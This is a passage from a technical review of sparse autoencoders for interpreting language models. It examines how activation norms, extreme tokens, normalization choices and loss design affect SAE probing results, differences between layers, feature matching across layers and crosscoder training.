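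To separate the effects, Naihin and Stambler kept the inner-product score and divided each token's loss by its norm or by its squared norm. *ScopeSAE* also divides the loss by the squared norm. Probing accuracy rose from 0.530 to 0.532 with the norm and 0.536 with the squared norm, while the cosine SAE reached 0.648.

Loss weights change how much the SAE learns from a token, but not how BatchTopK ranks the scores. Activations with large norms still have inflated scores, so their features take places from features on tokens with smaller norms. In a batch of 2,048 tokens with an average of 80 places each, 16 extreme tokens that each took 2,000 places would leave the others with an average of about 65.

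Competition for places is only part of the explanation. When TopK is applied to each token separately, the norm multiplies all of a token's scores equally, so it can change their order only through the offsets. The cosine score still raised probing accuracy from 0.731 to 0.802 in this setting, but the comparison is unfair because 92% of the standard SAE's features were dead. A fairer test used AbsTopK, which keeps the scores with the largest absolute values on each token. An inner-product SAE with norm-one encoder vectors had no dead features and reached an accuracy of 0.668, compared with 0.827 for the cosine SAE.

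Since the norm hardly affects the ranking in that test, its effect on the size of feature activations may matter more. For example, a probe that averages a feature's activation over a whole text would give one token of norm 10,000 as much weight as a hundred tokens of norm 100. This would also explain why swapping the scores alone swapped the probing results.

### An explained variance of −184

In the highest-norm quarter, the standard SAE's explained variance was −184, which means its squared error was 185 times the variance of the activations. Predicting the mean every time would have scored zero. The SAE's reconstructions in that quarter were 9.5 times as long as the activations. But in the other three quarters, its explained variance was within 0.006 of the cosine SAEs'. A reference SAE from the *SAEBench* team scored −136 in the highest-norm quarter, so a single faulty run is unlikely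 to be the cause.

This figure is hard to reconcile with an overall explained variance of 0.770. Both can hold on the same tokens only if the variance within the highest quarter is below 0.5% of the variance of all tokens. Naihin and Stambler do say that the quarter's variance is comparatively small, but Delisle and Tan's measurements on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B suggest otherwise. They found that 0.82% of tokens had more than 20 times the median norm, and that removing those tokens cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 99.1% to 2.5%. All of those tokens would fall in the highest quarter, making its variance larger than that of all tokens. Without them, the quarter would contain ordinary tokens with ordinary variance. The two explained-variance figures therefore probably come from different sets of tokens or different ways of averaging.

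Those extreme tokens are a known phenomenon. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the first token of a text, whatever it is, acquires enormous activation values in nearly all the models examined. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same transformation to it in every text. Full stops and line breaks can acquire enormous values in the same way when they attend mostly to themselves. The texts in Delisle and Tan's data were up to 128 tokens long, so a share of 0.82% is about what one extreme token per text would give.

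An inner-product score can fail on such a token. If the token's activation is 50 times as long as usual, a feature with a cosine of 0.02 gets the same score as a perfectly aligned feature would on an ordinary token. A trained BatchTopK SAE applies a fixed threshold, so many weakly aligned features can pass it, and their contributions add up to a reconstruction that is far too long.

The failure is especially severe if the SAE was not trained on such tokens. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, excluding activations with norms more than ten times the median. Outside the dominant direction, the error was 34% of the variance on ordinary tokens and 253 times the variance when extreme tokens were included. Naihin and Stambler list no such filter in their training settings, so filtering is only a possible cause of the −184.

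### How far the gain depends on the baseline

The extreme tokens probably account for much of what looks like norm detection. The unmatched standard features were active at an average norm of 9,689, 48 times the mean over all tokens. Ordinary tokens in the highest quarter could not produce an average that high, because Delisle and Tan found no tokens in this layer between 5 and 20 times the median norm.

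The standard SAE's probing score also varies considerably across Naihin and Stambler's experiments. All the rows below use BatchTopK on the same layer, with 65,536 features, of which 80 are active on average. The cosine SAEs have an exponent per feature, except in the score exchange, which used the adaptive cosine score.

| Experiment | Training tokens | Standard | Cosine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
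| Main comparison | 500 million | 0.667 | 0.813 | 0.146 |
| Comparison of selection rules | 50 million | 0.530 | 0.648 | 0.118 |
| Exchange of scores | 50 million | 0.694 | 0.766 | 0.072 |
| Comparison of sparsity levels | 50 million | 0.731 | 0.816 | 0.085 |

The cosine score does better in every comparison, so the direction of the effect looks reliable. The size of the effect looks less reliable, since two of the standard SAEs trained on 50 million tokens did better than the average of those trained on 500 million.

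The gain was only 0.034 on Gemma 2 2B. Naihin and Stambler attribute this to the model's small width of 2,304 coordinates, but Qwen3-4B has only 2,560 and gained 0.117. Another possible explanation is that the Gemma training data contained few extreme tokens. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found no extreme values in Gemma 2 2B when the text lacked the special token that normally starts it. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) also found that some of the extreme values in Mixtral-8x7B moved to the start token when it was present. If the Gemma SAEs were trained without the start token, extreme tokens would have caused few errors in the standard score. Removing extreme tokens from training and probing for both scores would test this directly, but Naihin and Stambler do not report doing so.

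### What the norm still contributes

The decoder has to reproduce activations at full length, so the SAE needs a way to recover their norm. At layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, activations have a typical norm of 407, while a cosine is never above one. A pure cosine score without a learned scale explained 0.9% of the variance there and left 97% of features dead. One variant instead selects features by cosine alone, then rescales the combined reconstruction to the activation's norm. At layer 18 it explained 76.7% of the variance and scored 0.783 on probing, so a token's norm need not affect its feature activations.

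Removing the norm may lose information about sentiment. On the dataset of positive and negative product reviews, accuracy was 0.795 for the variant that removes the norm entirely, 0.880 for the per-feature version, 0.924 for the version with one exponent and 0.915 for the standard SAE. Accuracy broadly rises with the amount of norm in the selection score, but these are single runs on one dataset, and the version with one exponent did no worse than the standard SAE.

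A cosine also depends on what else the activation contains. A feature of length 3 has a cosine of 0.6 in an activation of norm 5, but only 0.3 if unrelated content raises the norm to 10. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) makes the same point about the model's own normalization, which acts on the whole activation rather than on each feature separately. The cosine score therefore reflects a feature's strength in the sublayer's input, while the inner product is closer to its strength in the residual stream.

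To see which strength better predicts a feature's effect, Naihin and Stambler removed individual decoder directions from the activations and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In Pythia-2.8B, the cosine was the better predictor for nearly every feature at layer 8 but for only 40% at layer 24. The probing advantage also disappeared in the deep layers of Pythia and Falcon-7B. The cause of these deep-layer results is unclear. Both models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, and Naihin and Stambler suggest that subtracting the mean preserves some information about the norm. But LayerNorm removes overall scale just as RMSNorm does, because doubling an activation doubles both its deviations from the mean and their standard deviation.

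In Qwen3-8B the trend is the opposite. The cosine better predicts the effects of about 44% of features at layer 9, 65% at layer 18 and 78% at layer 27. Yet at layer 9, a cosine SAE trained on 50 million tokens scored 0.786 on probing, against 0.613 for the reference SAE trained on 500 million. So the cosine score can improve probing even where the inner product better predicts most features' effects. This is better explained by extreme tokens distorting the standard feature activations than by the norm being irrelevant to the model.

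## Whether differences between layers come from the model or the objective

The benefit of the cosine score varied with depth, as do most other SAE results. SAEs trained with the same λ on different layers of a model can differ several-fold in L0, and their errors and features differ too. Norms also change with depth, and many training objectives depend on norms, so these differences don't necessarily show something about the network, such as that its middle layers hold the most concepts.

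If we multiplied all of a layer's activations by a constant, the next sublayer's normalization would divide the constant out. So a difference between layers that such a rescaling could produce comes from the objective and is not evidence about what the network computes. Any other difference must come from the activations themselves or from some other part of training, such as stopping too early.

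### GPT-2 under a single penalty coefficient

Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, trained one SAE with 24,576 features on each residual stream layer of GPT-2 small, using 300 million tokens and the same λ for every layer. The table shows eight of the twelve layers. Layer 0 is the token embeddings, before any transformer layer has added its output. The average active feature is the sum of the feature activations divided by L0. The prediction loss is the language model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction; the unmodified model's loss is about 3.3.

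| Layer | L0 | Sum of feature activations | Average active feature | Unexplained variance | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.9% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 41.0 | 2.80 | 1.6% | 3.33 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 75.0 | 2.91 | 3.0% | 3.48 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 108.6 | 2.49 | 5.1% | 3.45 |
| 7 | 57.3 | 138.1 | 2.41 | 6.9% | 3.45 |
| 9 | 71.1 | 198.4 | 2.79 | 8.0% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 215.1 | 4.00 | 8.9% | 3.52 |
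| 11 | 59.2 | 270.1 | 4.57 | 6.7% | 3.57 |

L0 rises almost sixfold by layer 9 and is lower in the last two layers. How much of the rise came from the objective depends on one detail of the loss, and the post and its comments give three versions of it:

- The post, crediting Georg Lang, describes a plain squared error. Larger activations then weaken the effective penalty, so the objective would raise L0 with depth.
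- A commenter who was trying to replicate the results writes that the loss divides the squared error by the variance. The effective penalty then grows with the norm, so the objective would lower L0 with depth.
- Another commenter quotes the divisor from the code, and it contains a square root. The code would then divide each token's squared error by the length of its centred activation, so both terms would grow in proportion to the activations and scale would drop out.

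The quoted code is the most direct evidence, and Bloom's λ of 8 × 10⁻⁵ is plausible under it. The replicating commenter notes that the code averages the squared error over the 768 coordinates instead of summing it, so this λ is equivalent to a coefficient of about 0.061 on a summed error. If the decoder directions have norm one, the threshold for a lone feature is then about 3% of the length of the centred activation. Under a plain squared error, the threshold would be a length of 0.03, roughly a hundredth of the average active feature, which seems far too low to keep L0 at 15 in layer 1. Division by the variance is still possible, since "variance" could mean either the total or the average per coordinate, which differ by a factor of 768.

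A value of λ means little without such details. In an example of L1 training, Decode Research uses λ = 5 and turns on input normalization. If that option sets the mean norm to $\sqrt{n}$, as Anthropic's recipe does, the threshold in a model with 768 coordinates is 9% of the typical norm. The relative thresholds would then differ only threefold, although the values of λ differ by a factor of 62,500.

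Another pattern in the table holds whichever version of the loss is right. If the layers differed only in scale, all their SAEs would lie on one curve of relative error against L0, and a weaker effective penalty would raise L0 while lowering the error. Between layers 1 and 9, however, L0 and the unexplained variance both rose nearly fivefold, which no layer-wide constant could cause. The prediction loss, which does not depend on how the error is normalized, also got worse.

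Other aspects of the setup could still contribute. GPT-2 has a dominant direction, which can inflate the explained variance in some layers. The dictionaries were also all the same size. In the first four layers, between 14% and 20% of the features were dead, while every feature was in use from layer 6 onwards. The early dictionaries therefore had more features than they used, and the later ones may have had too few. Bloom's training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, suggests training larger SAEs on the later layers and tentatively attributes part of the trend to more true features there.

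The sizes of the feature activations fit that interpretation. From layer 1 to layer 9, the average activation of an active feature stays between 2.4 and 2.9, so the sum of activations grows almost entirely because more features are active. With the square root in the loss, a pure rescaling would enlarge the feature activations without changing L0. But under a plain squared error, scale alone could produce the same pattern. If feature sizes follow a power law, enlarging them all lifts many small features over the fixed threshold, and their small activations keep the average the same.

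### What remains after scaling the penalty

After finding tenfold differences in L0 between GPT-2's layers, Hu tried to remove the effect of scale. With the usual SAE design, L0 had tended to be higher where norms were larger. Hu's design passes each feature activation through tanh, which keeps it between zero and one, and lets the decoder norms vary. It also multiplies each layer's penalty by the square of that layer's mean norm. Letting the decoder norms vary would normally reopen the decoder-norm loophole, so Hu adds random noise in the encoder. The noise drowns out very small feature activations and pushes the SAE to use activations near zero or one.

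Under this objective, the balance between the squared error and the penalty does not depend on the scale of the activations. If the activations are α times as large, an SAE can divide its encoder weights by α and multiply its decoder directions by α, which leaves every feature activation unchanged. The squared error and the penalty then both grow by a factor of α², because the penalty uses the squared norm of the decoder directions.

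With this design, Hu found no significant positive relationship between a layer's norm and its L0, but L0 still rose and then fell with depth. Bloom's table shows a similar pattern, and its loss probably didn't depend on activation scale either. Hu conjectures, but did not test, that activations are more "discrete" at both ends of the network because the first layers start from a finite set of tokens and the last ones have to predict the next token.

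The evidence from the norms is weaker than it seems. GPT-2 small has only twelve layers, and Hu describes the fitted lines as unsatisfactory. A straight line fitted to data that rise and then fall can also be flat, even when the two quantities are related. The runs differed in λ and learning rate as well as in design, so the normalization may not be the only reason the relationship disappeared.

Hu also reports that the new design reconstructed activations about as well as the old one. The average L0 of the two groups matched only to within a factor of two, and one reader objected that a gap that size greatly affects reconstruction. Hu then compared the designs at layer 5, where their L0 values were nearly equal, and again saw no difference in how well the language model ran on the reconstructions. This supports the design at one layer but doesn't show whether the other layers would keep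 their order at matched L0.

### Predicting SAE performance from the shape of the activations

The shape of the activations might explain the rise and fall if scale doesn't. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on 844 SAEs from *Gemma Scope*, covering all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. Lieberum and colleagues had trained the SAEs on activations with the same mean squared norm at every layer, and Zaher and colleagues compared the layers at an interpolated L0 of 50, so norm growth and the choice of λ cannot explain much of what they found.

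To measure how quickly the error falls as the dictionary gets wider, they model the error at a fixed L0 as proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of features, and estimate α separately for each layer. (This α is unrelated to the scaling factor used so far.) Among three layers of Gemma 2 2B, α ranged from 0.12 to 0.23. Making the dictionary four times as wide would cut the error by 15% in the layer with the lowest α and by 27% in the layer with the highest.

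To predict the exponent, they used two main properties of a layer's activations:

- Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move from an activation to its near neighbours. The estimate compares the distances from each activation to its two nearest neighbours.
- Curvature describes how far the activations depart from a flat sheet. The estimate fits a flat subspace to the 30 nearest neighbours of a point and then to the nearest 200, and records how much the unexplained share of the variance grows.

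Curvature alone predicted the exponent of a held-out layer with an R² of 0.98 in the 2B model and 0.87 in the 9B model, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. This test is easy to pass because neighbouring layers are so similar. Zaher and colleagues therefore also held out a quarter of the network at a time, along with the layers bordering it, and compared predictions from geometry with predictions from depth alone.

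| Predictor | R², 2B, fitted to all layers | R², 2B, held-out quarters | R², 9B, fitted to all layers | R², 9B, held-out quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, cubic polynomial | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Depth, cubic spline | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

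Together, the two geometric measures predict the exponents well in unseen parts of the network. A formula fitted to the curvatures of the 2B model also predicted the exponents of the 9B model with an R² of 0.92, though the two models belong to the same family.

Outperforming the depth curves is less impressive, because those curves are polynomials and splines, which extrapolate badly. In a harder test, the researchers removed a smooth depth trend from the exponents, and geometry predicted none of the remaining variation. Depth also predicted nothing after they removed the part explained by geometry. The data therefore can't distinguish curvature from some other property that changes smoothly through the network.

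The curvature measure is also similar to the SAE error it is used to predict. The first measures how badly a low-dimensional flat subspace fits a neighbourhood of activations, and the second measures how badly a few directions fit each activation, so we should expect some agreement between them.

Zaher and colleagues avoided the problem of depth by using synthetic data. They generated 150 curved or flat surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, choosing the intrinsic dimension (between 4 and 16) and the curvature independently. They scaled every dataset to the same mean norm and trained TopK SAEs on it with $k = 32$ and between 256 and 4,096 features. The table gives the R² of each predictor for the 113 curved surfaces with intrinsic dimension seven or more.

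| Quantity predicted | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error of the widest dictionary | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly. The norm, $k$ and training rule were the same everywhere, so the shape of the data alone produced large differences between SAEs. This is the clearest evidence that some differences between layers could remain after any correction for scale. It does not show that activations in a language model lie on smooth surfaces like these.

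### Which measurements survive a change of normalization

In the synthetic data, dimension determines the exponent and curvature hardly matters, whereas in Gemma curvature is the best single predictor. Zaher and colleagues explain the mismatch by a floor, a part of the error that a wider dictionary does not remove. Suppose the removable part of the error is 0.10 and falls with an exponent of 0.4. Quadrupling the dictionary's width reduces it to 0.057. With a floor of 0.05, the total error falls only from 0.15 to 0.107, and a fit without a floor term gives an exponent of 0.24. If curvature raises the floor, it lowers the fitted exponent without changing how fast the removable part falls.

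Three layers of Gemma 2 2B have enough dictionary widths to estimate the floor. When the fit includes a floor, their exponents are nearly equal, at 0.38 to 0.40. The difference between exponents of 0.23 and 0.12 thus comes almost entirely from the floor.

Multiplying all of a layer's errors by a constant doesn't change the exponent, with or without a floor. Doubling the errors in the example gives totals of 0.30 and 0.215, which still correspond to an exponent of 0.24, but the floor doubles too. Comparing exponents between layers is therefore safer than comparing floors or other error levels, such as the peak in reconstruction error that Zaher and colleagues report in Gemma's middle layers.

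Their error levels depend on one such factor. They divide each token's squared error by its full squared norm, without first subtracting the layer's mean activation. If the mean vector accounts for a share $s$ of the average squared norm, then for a layer as a whole

$$\text{uncentred error} = (1 - s) \times \text{centred error}$$

Suppose SAEs for two layers each leave 20% of the variance unexplained. If the mean vector is zero in one layer and accounts for 75% of the average squared norm in the other, their uncentred errors are 20% and 5%. The second SAE looks four times as good because it reproduces a constant, which the decoder offset can do without any features. Bloom's first figures for explained variance were also computed without centring. After a commenter pointed this out, Bloom recomputed the figures for two layers with centring and got very similar values.

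As a check, Zaher and colleagues repeated their analysis with the cosine distance between each activation and its reconstruction, and the predictions barely changed. This rules out distortion from differences in length between the two, but not from a large mean vector, which makes all activations point in similar directions and so makes all the angles small. The cosine distance is also about half the normalized squared error when errors are small and at right angles to the activation, so the two measures should agree in that case.

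When the divisor is each token's own norm, it does not cancel exactly from the exponent because it determines how much each token counts, even though it does not depend on dictionary width. If the error falls faster with width on activations with large norms than on those with small norms, weighting the tokens differently changes the exponent. Averaging only the middle 90% of the errors, as Zaher and colleagues do, reduces the influence of extreme tokens, but the exponent still depends on the weighting.

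Incomplete training could also affect the exponents. In layers 0 and 1 of the 9B model, the SAE with about 128,000 features had a higher error than the one with 16,000 at an L0 of 50. A wider dictionary can always do at least as well if training finds its optimum, so the wider SAE must not have reached its optimum. If some layers need more tokens to converge than others, they will seem to gain less from extra width, even though every layer had the same training budget at a given width.

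Rescaling a whole layer or adding a constant vector to it doesn't change the geometric measures, but changing the relative scale of directions can. Stretching one direction tenfold changes which activations are neighbours, and so can change the estimated dimension and curvature. The SAE's squared error also depends on the relative scale of directions. Zaher and colleagues suggest measuring distances by how much the model's predictions change instead, but did not compute these distances. Their results thus support a joint explanation, in which curvature depends on both the network's activations and the distance measure used in the objective.

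### Following features from one layer to the next

Scale also matters when testing whether a feature continues into the next layer. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, which pairs the features of two SAEs one to one by comparing their weights. They applied it mainly to *Gemma Scope* SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and noticed that the average JumpReLU threshold grows with the activation norm. Some of that growth occurs because Lieberum and colleagues multiply each layer's thresholds by that layer's scaling constant after training.

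To use this information, Balagansky and colleagues fold the thresholds into the weights. They multiply each decoder direction by the feature's threshold θ and divide its encoder weights and offset by θ. Every threshold then equals one, and the SAE's output is unchanged. For two features with norm-one directions $u$ and $v$, the squared distance between their folded decoder vectors is

$$\lVert \theta_1 u - \theta_2 v \rVert^2 = \theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 - 2\theta_1\theta_2\cos(u, v)$$

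Folding is meant to account for the growth of norms, but a layer-wide factor cannot change how the decoder vectors are paired. Because the pairing is one to one, the θ² terms in the total squared distance are the same for every pairing, so the best pairing is the one with the largest sum of $\theta_1\theta_2\cos(u, v)$. Multiplying every threshold in one layer by a constant scales this sum equally for every pairing. Folding therefore changes the decoder pairing only by giving more weight to features with high thresholds.

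The norm can also affect the result through the encoder weights, which the method compares too. Folding makes the decoder vectors longer and the encoder vectors shorter as the thresholds grow, so the decoder has more influence on the matching in later layers. Balagansky and colleagues found that matching on the decoder alone worked about as well as using all the weights, while matching on the encoder alone worked poorly. Part of the benefit of folding may therefore come from reducing the encoder's influence.

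Folding does seem to improve the pairing of features. A language model that compared written descriptions of the paired features rated more pairs as similar after folding, and the paired features were also active together more often. The paper's other comparison is weaker evidence because it evaluates both pairings by the distance between folded weights, which folded matching minimizes.

SAE Match found almost no features with the same meaning in adjacent early layers, and the number began to increase only after layer 10. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to uneven sparsity, though it could also suggest that the network reorganizes its features early on and preserves them later. The SAEs they used for layers 0 to 5 had L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59, 125 and 68. When they chose SAEs with more similar L0, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations better.

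However, uneven sparsity cannot be the whole explanation. From layer 5 to layer 10, L0 changes only from 68 to 77, yet the number of pairs with the same meaning is still close to zero. The paper also suggests that early features may mix several meanings, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared feature activations instead of weights, using Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs and 10 million tokens. For each pair of features in adjacent layers, they computed four measures:

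- The correlation between the two feature activations.
- Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.
- Sufficiency, how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is.
- Necessity, how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is.

The last three need a rule for when a feature counts as active. A fixed cut-off would include more features in layers with larger activations, so Balcells and colleagues count a feature as active when its activation is at least 20% of its own maximum. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant changes neither the correlation nor which features count as active under this rule. But the maximum comes from a single token, so one extreme activation can raise a feature's cut-off far above its ordinary values.

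When a match required a correlation of at least 0.95, more than half of the features at each layer appeared or disappeared, and the share rose to 80% in the later layers. These measures don't depend on scale, but the SAEs still differ in sparsity. The average feature in use is active about 27% more often at layer 3 than at layer 2. An on-or-off feature that became active that much more often could have a correlation of at most 0.89 with its earlier version, even if it was still active on all the same tokens as before. This limit is less strict for graded activations, because weak activations contribute little to a correlation.

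The increase in disappearing features in later layers is more likely to come from the network, or from dictionaries that are too small for those layers, than from sparsity. L0 rises by 20% to 37% per layer over the first five layers, but mostly by less than 15% after that. If mismatched L0 were the main cause, the disappearances should be concentrated in the early layers.

To test whether the next layer's SAE had missed features that seemed to disappear, Balcells and colleagues compared the features' activations with that SAE's reconstruction error along their decoder directions. They saw no sign that the features remained in the error, and suggest that they may have split or merged. Random initialization could also explain many of the apparent disappearances, since Paulo and Belrose, using a different matching criterion, could match fewer than half of the features even between SAEs for the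 same layer.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

The most direct test is to train on a rescaled copy of a layer. A researcher could multiply the layer 4 activations of Llama 3.1 8B by 8.8, to match the norm of layer 28, and train an SAE with λ and all other settings unchanged. Suppose L0 is 20 on the original layer, 40 on the copy and 120 at layer 28. Scale would then account for a factor of two in L0, and the remaining differences between the layers for a factor of three. Shrinking layer 28 to the norm of layer 4 would show whether these factors depend on which layer is rescaled.

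The same test would have settled the argument over Bloom's loss, because L0 should respond differently to larger activations under each of the three versions. If L0 changes under a supposedly scale-free objective, then some setting, such as a starting threshold or a bandwidth, still has units.

Scaling by a single constant cannot reproduce a difference in dominant directions. To reproduce it, the researcher also enlarges the copy's dominant direction alone until it holds the same share of the variance as in the other layer. Comparing the copies with and without this second change would show how much of the difference between layers comes from the overall norm and how much from one direction inflating it.

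Training dictionaries on each layer at several values of λ or $k$ would give a curve of error against L0 for each layer. If the curves coincide, the layers differ only in where a given λ falls on the curve. If one layer's curve is higher throughout, that layer is harder to describe with a dictionary of that size. If the curves cross, which layer is harder to describe depends on L0. Repeating the comparison with wider dictionaries would test whether a layer such as GPT-2's layer 9 is hard to describe or merely needs more features.

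The measured errors also need to be comparable. Reporting both centred and uncentred errors, along with the mean vector's share of the squared norm, lets readers convert one to the other. Text length should also stay the same. The commenter who tried to replicate Bloom's results found much worse prediction losses until the test texts were limited to 128 tokens, the length used in training.

Claims about the features themselves again need a baseline from several seeds per layer, at the same L0 and under the same matching criterion. If 40% of features match between seeds and 36% match between neighbouring layers, the match rate between layers is only a tenth lower than the baseline.

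## Dictionaries trained jointly on several layers or models

Instead of training a dictionary on each layer and matching the features afterwards, researchers can train one dictionary on all the layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced this method at Anthropic and called it a crosscoder. Each feature has a single activation per token but a separate decoder direction in every layer:

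$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l w_i^l \cdot x^l + b_i\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^l = b^l + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^l$$

Here $x^l$ is the token's activation at layer $l$, and $w_i^l$ and $d_i^l$ are the encoder and decoder vectors of feature $i$ for that layer. The loss adds up the layers:

$$L(x) = \sum_l \lVert x^l - \hat{x}^l \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x) \sum_l \lVert d_i^l \rVert$$

Directions in different layers belong to the same feature if they are present on the same tokens. A concept that the residual stream carries through 18 layers therefore needs one feature instead of 18. The same loss works for two models, with models in place of layers.

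### Why each layer is scaled first

Suppose activations have a norm of 10 in one layer and 100 in another. A 10% error has length 1 in the first layer and 10 in the second, so the squared errors add 1 and 100 to the loss. The crosscoder would mostly learn to reconstruct the second layer. The sparsity penalty is only ten times as large in the second layer, while the squared error is a hundred times as large, so relative to the error, the penalty is ten times as strong in the first layer.

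Separate SAEs can correct for differences in activation scale between layers by using a different sparsity coefficient λ for each layer. A crosscoder has one λ for all its layers, so changing it cannot restore the balance between them. The constants used to scale each layer's activations therefore act as weights on the layers, like the table weights in multiple factor analysis, and are more than a choice of units.

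Lindsey and colleagues scale each layer separately so that all layers contribute comparably to the loss. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), whose method learns to predict one model's activations from another's, does this by standardizing with a single mean and standard deviation per layer.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) scales both models' activations to the same median norm, $\sqrt{(n_1+n_2)/2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the models' widths. One of its comparisons is between GPT-oss 20B, which has a width of 2,880, and a Qwen3-8B variant, which has a width of 4,096. If each model's activations had been scaled to a median norm of its own $\sqrt{n}$, the same relative error would have counted 1.42 times as much in the wider model. Using the median also keeps a few extreme tokens from determining the scale.

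### Summing the decoder norms or taking their joint norm

The penalty above sums a feature's decoder norms across layers. The alternative is to concatenate its decoder vectors and penalize their joint norm, $\sqrt{\sum_l \lVert d_i^l \rVert^2}$. For a feature with norm 1 in a single layer, both penalties equal 1. For a feature with norm 1 in each of two layers, the penalty is 2 under the sum and 1.41 under the joint norm. With 18 layers, it is 18 under the sum and 4.24 under the joint norm.

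A simple case shows which features each penalty favours. Let a feature appear alone, always with size $a_l$ in layer $l$. Under the sum, the best reconstruction subtracts λ/2 from the size in every layer and drops any layer where the size is below λ/2. The joint norm instead multiplies all the sizes by the same factor, $1 - \lambda/(2A)$, where $A = \sqrt{\sum_l a_l^2}$, so the feature stays in all its layers or disappears from all of them. This is the group lasso's behaviour. With λ = 0.8:

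| | First layer | Second layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True size | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Sum of norms | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint norm | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Summing the norms therefore favours features confined to a few layers or to one model, while the joint norm favours features spread over many. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) also reports that, in practice, summing the norms encourages features exclusive to one model and the joint norm does not produce them.

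Lindsey and colleagues used the sum of per-layer decoder norms in all their experiments. The sum helps uncover layer-specific features and makes the loss comparable with the combined loss of separate SAEs, which also penalizes each layer separately. They acknowledge that the joint norm gives a better trade-off between squared error and L0 across the whole model.

The method of counting active features also affects the comparison with SAEs. On an 18-layer model, the crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate SAEs with the same total number of features, but needed about twice the compute to reach a given loss. Its advantage looked much larger when Lindsey and colleagues plotted squared error against L0, because a crosscoder feature counts once for all 18 layers, while separate SAEs can count the same concept 18 times. The crosscoder describes the whole model with fewer active features,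 but its description of any single layer is not necessarily sparser.

### Do features fade after their peak?

To see which layers features appear in, Lindsey and colleagues plotted the decoder norms of 50 random features across the 18 layers, scaling each feature's norms so that the largest was one. Most features' norms peaked in one layer and decayed on both sides, sometimes suddenly but often gradually. Many features kept a substantial norm in most layers.

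Decoder norms are in the units of the scaled activations, so scaling alone can make a feature's norm fade across layers. A norm that rises and then falls is therefore not enough to show that the network builds the feature up and then removes it.

The following example is not from Lindsey and colleagues' note. If three layers have norms of 10, 20 and 40, and a feature has a raw size of 2 in each, scaling every layer to norm one changes the feature's sizes to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The plot would show these as 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the feature seems to fade although its raw size never changes. The summed penalty exaggerates this fading. With λ = 0.12, it subtracts 0.06 from each scaled size, leaving 0.14, 0.04 and 0, so the feature seems to vanish in the third layer.

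The effect could be large over 18 layers. If norms grow by 4.5% per layer, as in GPT2-XL, the scaled size of a feature with constant raw size falls to 47% of its first value by the last layer. At Llama 3.1 8B's 9.5%, it falls to 21%. But growing norms can't explain the rise before a peak, because a feature's scaled size rises only if its raw size grows faster than the stream's norm.

A feature's decoder norm may fade after its peak layer only because of how each layer's activations were normalized. Plotting the norms in raw units, by multiplying each one by the constant that divided that layer's activations, would test this. If the curve is flat after the peak, the fading came from normalization. If it still falls, either the network weakens the feature or the L1 penalty suppresses it, and regressing each layer's raw activations on the feature activation would help tell which. Delisle and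 Tan already convert their crosscoders to original activation units before matching features and computing errors.

The scaled plot is still informative because each layer normalizes its input. A feature that stays the same size while the residual stream grows therefore makes up a smaller share of the input to later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that decoder directions drift substantially across layers, even where the norm stays high, though they are much more stable than chance. Scaling a layer by a constant doesn't affect directions, so this finding still holds. It counts against the simplest version of the derivation, in which the residual stream carries a feature unchanged. However, a decoder direction could change even if the original feature doesn't, because later layers may add related content on the same tokens.

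Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found much flatter profiles. They trained crosscoders on eight consecutive middle layers and divided the sum of each feature's decoder norms by the largest one, which gives 8 when the norms are equal across layers. The average on Pythia-410M was above 7. They don't mention scaling individual layers in their training description, and without such scaling the derivation predicts flat profiles for features of constant raw size. But this is a weak test, because at the 5.6% growth per layer measured in Pythia 6.9B, scaling would lower such a feature's score only from 8 to 6.7. They also used BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty to remove small decoder norms.

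A feature can have similar decoder norms across all layers but depend on only a few of them. When Demou and colleagues set one layer's input to zero at a time and measured the change in each feature's activation, the same ratio averaged only about 2. Most features got their activation from one or two layers but wrote to all eight. Tying the layers' weights together and randomly hiding layers during training roughly doubled the ratio. This wider dependence did not improve single-feature probing on Pythia-410M, where the F1 score was 74.3 without the hiding and 68.1 with it.

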